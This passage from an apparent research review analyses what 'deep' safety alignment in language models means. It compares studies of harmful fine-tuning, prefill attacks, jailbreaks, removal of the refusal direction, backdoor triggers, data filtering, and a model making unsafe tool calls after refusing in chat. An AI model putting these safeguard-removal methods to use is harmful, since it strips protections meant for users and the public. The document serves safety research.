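The paper's main conclusion is that no method achieved three desirable properties together: refusal does not depend on a few components, making the model safer does not reduce its abilities, and developers can correct its safety behaviour with small, local changes. For example, adding the refusal direction to the Llama models' activations quickly destroyed their performance on a knowledge test. The Gemma models kept their knowledge under the same treatment, but adjusting one attention head did not reliably correct their behaviour.

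The researchers call this a "trilemma", which suggests that the properties conflict, but results from nine trained models can't establish that. A better training method might achieve all three. The paper's case against ORPO rests heavily on mistaken refusals, and its case against reasoning training rests heavily on the computation needed to generate the reasoning. Both are drawbacks, but neither is a direct measure of the three properties.

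### Which senses moved together

The next table lists the associations researchers have measured, including a few from experiments described earlier. The models have between one and nine billion parameters, and most of the experiments involve only one or two training methods. The studies also use different judges, so the table gives only the direction of each result.

| Senses compared | Result | Study |
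|---|---|---|
| Token position and optimised prompts | Moved together in Llama-2 | Qi and colleagues |
| Token position and paraphrased prompts | Came apart in Gemma 2 | *Any-Depth Alignment* |
| Token position and fine-tuning | Moved together, but only partly for harmful data | Qi and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning and removal of the refusal direction | Moved together under TAR, came apart under ART | Kuo and colleagues |
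| Fine-tuning and prompts | Moved together for harmless data in unlearned models; unclear in models trained to refuse | Che and colleagues |
| Concentration in few components and prompts | Came apart in Gemma 2 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Layer location and prompts | Location stayed late while resistance varied widely | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Layer location and fine-tuning | Freezing the layers that mattered moved the damage elsewhere | Lee and colleagues |
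| Capability removal and fine-tuning | Moved together when developers filtered the training data | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Token position and layer location | No joint test known | – |
| Token position and capability removal | No joint test known | – |
| Token position and generalisation to novel contexts | No joint test known | – |
| Fine-tuning and generalisation to novel contexts | No joint test known | – |

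The missing tests of generalisation matter most for agents. Recovery training teaches a model to break off a harmful answer in chat, but nobody seems to have checked whether the same model is more likely to stop halfway through a harmful series of tool calls. Researchers could test this by giving the same tasks to versions of one model with and without recovery training, first in chat and then with tools.

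## Why published claims about depth appear to contradict each other

Some researchers report that ten examples remove a model's safety training, and others report that most of it survives further training. Such claims conflict only if they are about the same measurement, and often they aren't. Readers can check by restating each claim to include the behaviour, the test, the attacker's budget, the comparison model and the outcome measure, and then asking whether both could be true.

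### Rewriting two claims about one model

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on text with a short safety verdict after roughly every hundred words, so that it would learn to check its own output. Their results support two claims that sound incompatible.

| | "It resists harmful fine-tuning" | "Harmful fine-tuning breaks it" |
|---|---|---|
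| Behaviour | Refusing harmful requests | The same |
| Test | Fine-tuning on harmful requests and answers | The same |
| Attacker's budget | Can only send data to the developer's fine-tuning service | Controls all the data and how each reply begins |
| Comparison | A standard model of the same size, which ended above 75% | The same model on the developer's service |
| Outcome | 7% of requests fulfilled, according to an AI judge | 79.5% fulfilled |

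Both claims are true. In the first test, the developer mixed about 30 of its own training examples into the attacker's data and started each reply with a token that prompts a safety verdict. Without these two measures, even fine-tuning on school mathematics raised the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled from zero to about 21 per cent.

Claims about layers or weights often involve no attacker, so the line for the budget stays empty.

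### Six findings behind "fundamentally shallow"

Li and colleagues write in their review of earlier work that evidence suggests post-training alignment is "fundamentally shallow". Between them, six of the findings they cite concern several different properties.

| Finding | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples can undo refusals | Fine-tuning resistance |
| Planted backdoors survive safety training | Generalisation to a trigger that the safety training never included |
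| Alignment mainly changes the first few tokens | Token-position depth |
| A small share of neurons is critical for safety | Parameter sparsity |
| A single direction can control refusal | How simple a change is enough to stop refusals |
| Models tend to revert to pretrained behaviour | A theory of fine-tuning resistance |

All six claims could be true without describing the same property. If "shallow" means easy to remove, the first two even support opposite conclusions about whether trained behaviour is shallow. Ten examples remove a behaviour that developers trained into the model, whereas a backdoor is a trained behaviour that later training fails to remove. The idea that safety training often has little effect in situations it didn't cover might reconcile them, but it is a claim about generalisation and doesn't explain why ten examples are enough.

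Li and colleagues also write that the fragility "arises because" of the early tokens, the few neurons and the single direction. Only the early tokens have direct experimental support as a cause of the fine-tuning result, which comes from Qi and colleagues' experiment protecting the first five tokens. Editing a few neurons or removing one direction can stop refusals, but fine-tuning may work differently. When researchers froze the weights or layers that seemed to matter, enough harmful fine-tuning still removed refusals by changing others. The ART defence made the refusal direction harder to remove but gave no protection against fine-tuning.

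Qi and colleagues argue more cautiously that shallow alignment may be a source of many vulnerabilities. Ulurmak and Kurban, who are also cautious about where safety is located in a model, accept that localised components suggest some refusal behaviour is modular, but not that safety as a whole is a filter added to the model.

A literature review has to be brief, and this one is meant to motivate safety training during pretraining. Li and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence for that approach. They compared a model trained on safety verdicts during pretraining with one that learned the same verdicts only in post-training. Both models withstood harmless fine-tuning on the developer's service. Under harmful fine-tuning, the second model quickly lost the behaviour, while the first kept it better. The comparison holds the behaviour, test, budget and outcome measure fixed, but it doesn't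 separate the timing of the training from its amount, because the first model had also seen far more verdicts.

### From token divergence to "deep and persistent"

Sun and colleagues found that their reasoning model's predictions on harmful requests differed from the original model's at many token positions. They infer from this "a deep and persistent change" in its reasoning and answers.

In describing the analysis, the team doesn't say whose responses it used for the comparison, and the interpretation depends on this. If it used prewritten harmful responses, a sustained difference would suggest that the trained model resists continuing them, but if it used the trained model's own responses, the difference could come from a learned format. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on 100 examples that assess the request, identify the harm, justify the decision, refuse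 and offer a safe alternative. A model that had only learned to follow this format for harmful requests could diverge throughout those responses and hardly at all on ordinary tasks, which is what the team observed.

Their results on the Beyond Safe Answers benchmark are better evidence about reasoning, because it scores the safety of a model's reasoning separately from that of its answer. The seven-billion-parameter version gave safe answers 98.9 per cent of the time, and its reasoning passed 77.9 per cent of the time. A model trained with a single reward for overall safety gave safe answers just as often, but its reasoning passed only 27.3 per cent of the time.

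To show that the reasoning also determines the answer, the researchers would have to intervene on it. They could replace the model's safety assessment with neutral text and see whether it still refuses, or plant harmful reasoning and see whether it recovers. The experiments in *ShallowDefend* that forced a model to write COMPLY or REFUSE are interventions of this kind. If "persistent" means lasting through later training, the researchers would have to test that separately by fine-tuning the model and then measuring its reasoning again.

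### "A few examples remove it" and "most of it persists"

As rewritten here, the two claims can both be true. The first is that ten harmful examples made two chat models from 2023 answer at least half of a set of harmful requests. The second is that four small models, trained to act more carefully in simulated tasks, kept most of that improvement after training for helpfulness.

The word "safety" covers quite different behaviours in these studies. In one of Plaut's tasks, the user asks the agent to send firefighters to a burning building. Refusing could be one of the least safe responses, but a test that counts refusals would score it as safe. Plaut also cites two studies in which training agents for helpfulness or agentic skills weakened safety, as measured by their responses to harmful requests. Tool use alone therefore can't explain why safety persisted in Plaut's tests.

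The training method may also have helped the safety training persist. Plaut used a form of preference optimisation that discourages a model from moving far from a reference model, which during the helpfulness training was the safety-trained model. An attacker would have no reason to include this restraint. Halving its strength left the average persistence unchanged, so it may not be the main explanation, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks would test this better.

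### "It is only a few tokens deep" and "it sits in the middle layers"

Every token passes through all the layers, so the middle layers could trigger a refusal at the first token and have almost no effect on the hundredth. A study of layers would contradict the claim about tokens only if it showed that safety training still changes what those layers contribute far into a harmful answer.

Claims about layers can also appear to conflict because different tests point to different layers of the same model. Nguyen and colleagues measured the gap between average activations on harmful and harmless requests, relative to the size of the activations. In the Llama and Qwen models trained with ordinary supervision or preference optimisation, this gap peaked between layers 22 and 30 and then declined. Activation patching had its largest effect in later layers.

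In the supervised Qwen model, adding the refusal direction where the gap was largest cut jailbreak success by 28 percentage points. Adding it where patching had the largest effect cut jailbreak success by only 11 points. The best place to strengthen refusal therefore differed from the place where copied activations transferred it most strongly.

### "The model is now deeply aligned" and "it still fails under attack"

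Qi and colleagues reported that one Llama-2 model recovered from harmful openings but still became unsafe after fine-tuning on harmful examples. These results don't conflict, because the first concerns depth in token position and the second concerns resistance to fine-tuning.

Separating the senses of depth doesn't resolve the apparent contradiction when the attack is itself a prefill. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that similar recovery training gave a Gemma model less protection as the prefill grew longer. Researchers then have to report depth as a number, such as the longest prefill after which the model still refuses 90 per cent of the time. The 90 per cent threshold would be arbitrary, but sharing one would let them compare models.

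### "It resists thousands of training steps" and "it has no disposition to refuse"

Both statements describe the models that O'Brien and colleagues protected only by filtering their training data. These models resisted fine-tuning because they lacked knowledge of biological threats, not because they had been trained to refuse.

Filtering pretraining data does not make every unwanted behaviour hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked models that another team had pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. These models were not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data, which fits the distinction O'Brien and colleagues draw between precise knowledge and general tendencies.

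### Which inferences hold between senses

Some inferences about attacks follow from a simple rule. If every attack in a set *A* is also in a set *B*, then

$$\max_{a\in A}h(a)\;\le\;\max_{b\in B}h(b)$$

where *h* is the harm that an attack achieves against one model, measured the same way throughout. Someone with a copy of the weights can leave them unchanged and simply write prompts. A model that withstands every attack available to that person therefore also withstands every prompt, but the reverse doesn't follow.

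Tests sample only a few attacks from each set, so their results can break the rule. In one of the 65 models that Che and colleagues tested, the best prompt recovered more knowledge than the best fine-tuning attack. Their fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps, so a longer attack might have reversed that result.

| Inference | Does it hold? | Condition or counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge is absent, so no prompt can draw it out | Yes | The prompt must not supply the missing facts, and the model must be unable to work them out |
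| The aligned and base models make identical predictions after token ten, so a ten-token prefill removes the protection | Yes | The predictions must match on the text that follows the prefill |
| No attack by someone with the weights succeeds, so no prompt does | Yes | The tests must cover prompts as well as changes to the weights |
| Prompts fail to draw the knowledge out, so it is absent | No | Fine-tuning recovered knowledge from a Circuit Breakers model after prompts had recovered almost none |
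| A few components carry refusal, so prompts will get past it | No | Reasoning training made one MLP dominant in a Llama model, which resisted one set of jailbreaks better than the supervised version |
| Many components carry refusal, so prompts will fail | No | Refusal was spread evenly in a supervised Gemma model that often failed against jailbreaks |
| Refusal depends on late layers, so it acts late in a response | No | Late layers also help to compute the first token |
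| The model refuses in chat, so it will act safely with tools | No | Qwen3-14B made unsafe tool calls on about half the requests it had refused in chat |
| Developers removed the harmful documents, so the capability is absent | No | A model can infer harmful answers from harmless text |

Li and colleagues demonstrated the last of these in an artificial world where compounds cause good or bad health outcomes. They removed every text that explained how to cause a bad outcome, but kept texts that described what each compound does, including its harmful effects. After ordinary post-training, the model refused direct requests to cause harm. When they prefilled the start of its reply, it gave harmful answers 30.6 per cent of the time, apparently by reversing what it had read about harmful effects. Removing all mention of bad outcomes cut this rate nearly to zero, but also reduced accuracy on safe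 questions from 73 to 54 per cent.

This limits how useful the first inference in the table is to a developer. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge is protected against prompts that ask for it, but removing the obviously dangerous documents doesn't guarantee that the model lacks it, because the model may infer it from the documents that remain. How often models do this with real scientific text is unclear, because the experiment used a very small model and relations that were easy to reverse.

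### The case for a single notion of depth

If many failures have the same cause, studying them under seven names could make that cause harder to find. Qi and colleagues proposed shallow alignment as a unifying concept, and some of their evidence is good.

The constraint on the first five tokens also worked against backdoor attacks, which fine-tune a model to keep refusing ordinary harmful requests but answer those that contain a trigger. Without the constraint, triggered requests succeeded 90.9 per cent of the time on Llama-2 and 82.3 per cent on Gemma. With it, the rates were 10.9 and 1.9 per cent. The opening tokens therefore mattered across attacks that used quite different data.

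A theory of a common cause is more convincing if it predicts a failure it wasn't built to explain. Lyu and colleagues' account of shallow alignment correctly predicted one such failure, that harmful text could redirect a response even after a refusal had begun. They also cite work in which training a model to withstand small changes to its token embeddings (its numerical representations of tokens) made it more resistant to three kinds of jailbreak. This suggests that some attacks on a model's internals exploit the same weakness as jailbreak prompts.

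The statistical evidence is weaker. Che and colleagues somewhat improved their predictions of a model's worst result under prompt attacks by adding the results of tampering attacks to those of prompt attacks, which raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. But if depth were a single quantity, one pattern should have dominated their results, and they needed three to account for most of the variation.

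*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), a version of Bach and colleagues' paper, takes the idea of a common cause too far by attributing adversarial attacks in general to incomplete learning at later token positions. If that were right, recovery training should have helped the Gemma model against AutoDAN's paraphrased requests, but it did not.

A shared cause is plausible for prefilling, optimised strings and some fine-tuning attacks, at least in the older models where researchers have tested the link. There is little reason to extend that explanation to paraphrased requests, sparse weights or missing knowledge. "Shallow" can be a useful name for a hypothesis about why several attacks work, but it leaves out too much as a description of a test result. A developer who hears that a model is "deeply aligned" might wrongly assume that its weights are safe to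 publish. Nguyen and colleagues similarly warn against treating alignment as something that a model either has or lacks.

### Disagreements that remain

TAR's developers and an independent team ran the same attacks on the same published model but got conflicting results. Rewording the claims can't reconcile these results, and the original claim of resistance was too strong.

There is also a real dispute about why filtered models learn dangerous material slowly. O'Brien and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge, while Rosati and colleagues attribute it to the way the weights represent what the model computes. Each explanation could account for part of the effect.

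Researchers disagree about whether refusal is controlled by one direction or several. A useful test would be to remove the usual direction, search for another that controls refusal, and repeat until none remains. The answer may differ between models.

Other disagreements are about which attackers matter. O'Brien and colleagues consider 10,000 steps a large improvement over earlier defences but not very many in absolute terms, because anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. Two readers, one worried about a well-funded laboratory and the other about a careless hobbyist, could accept every measurement in the paper and still disagree about whether the protection is deep enough.
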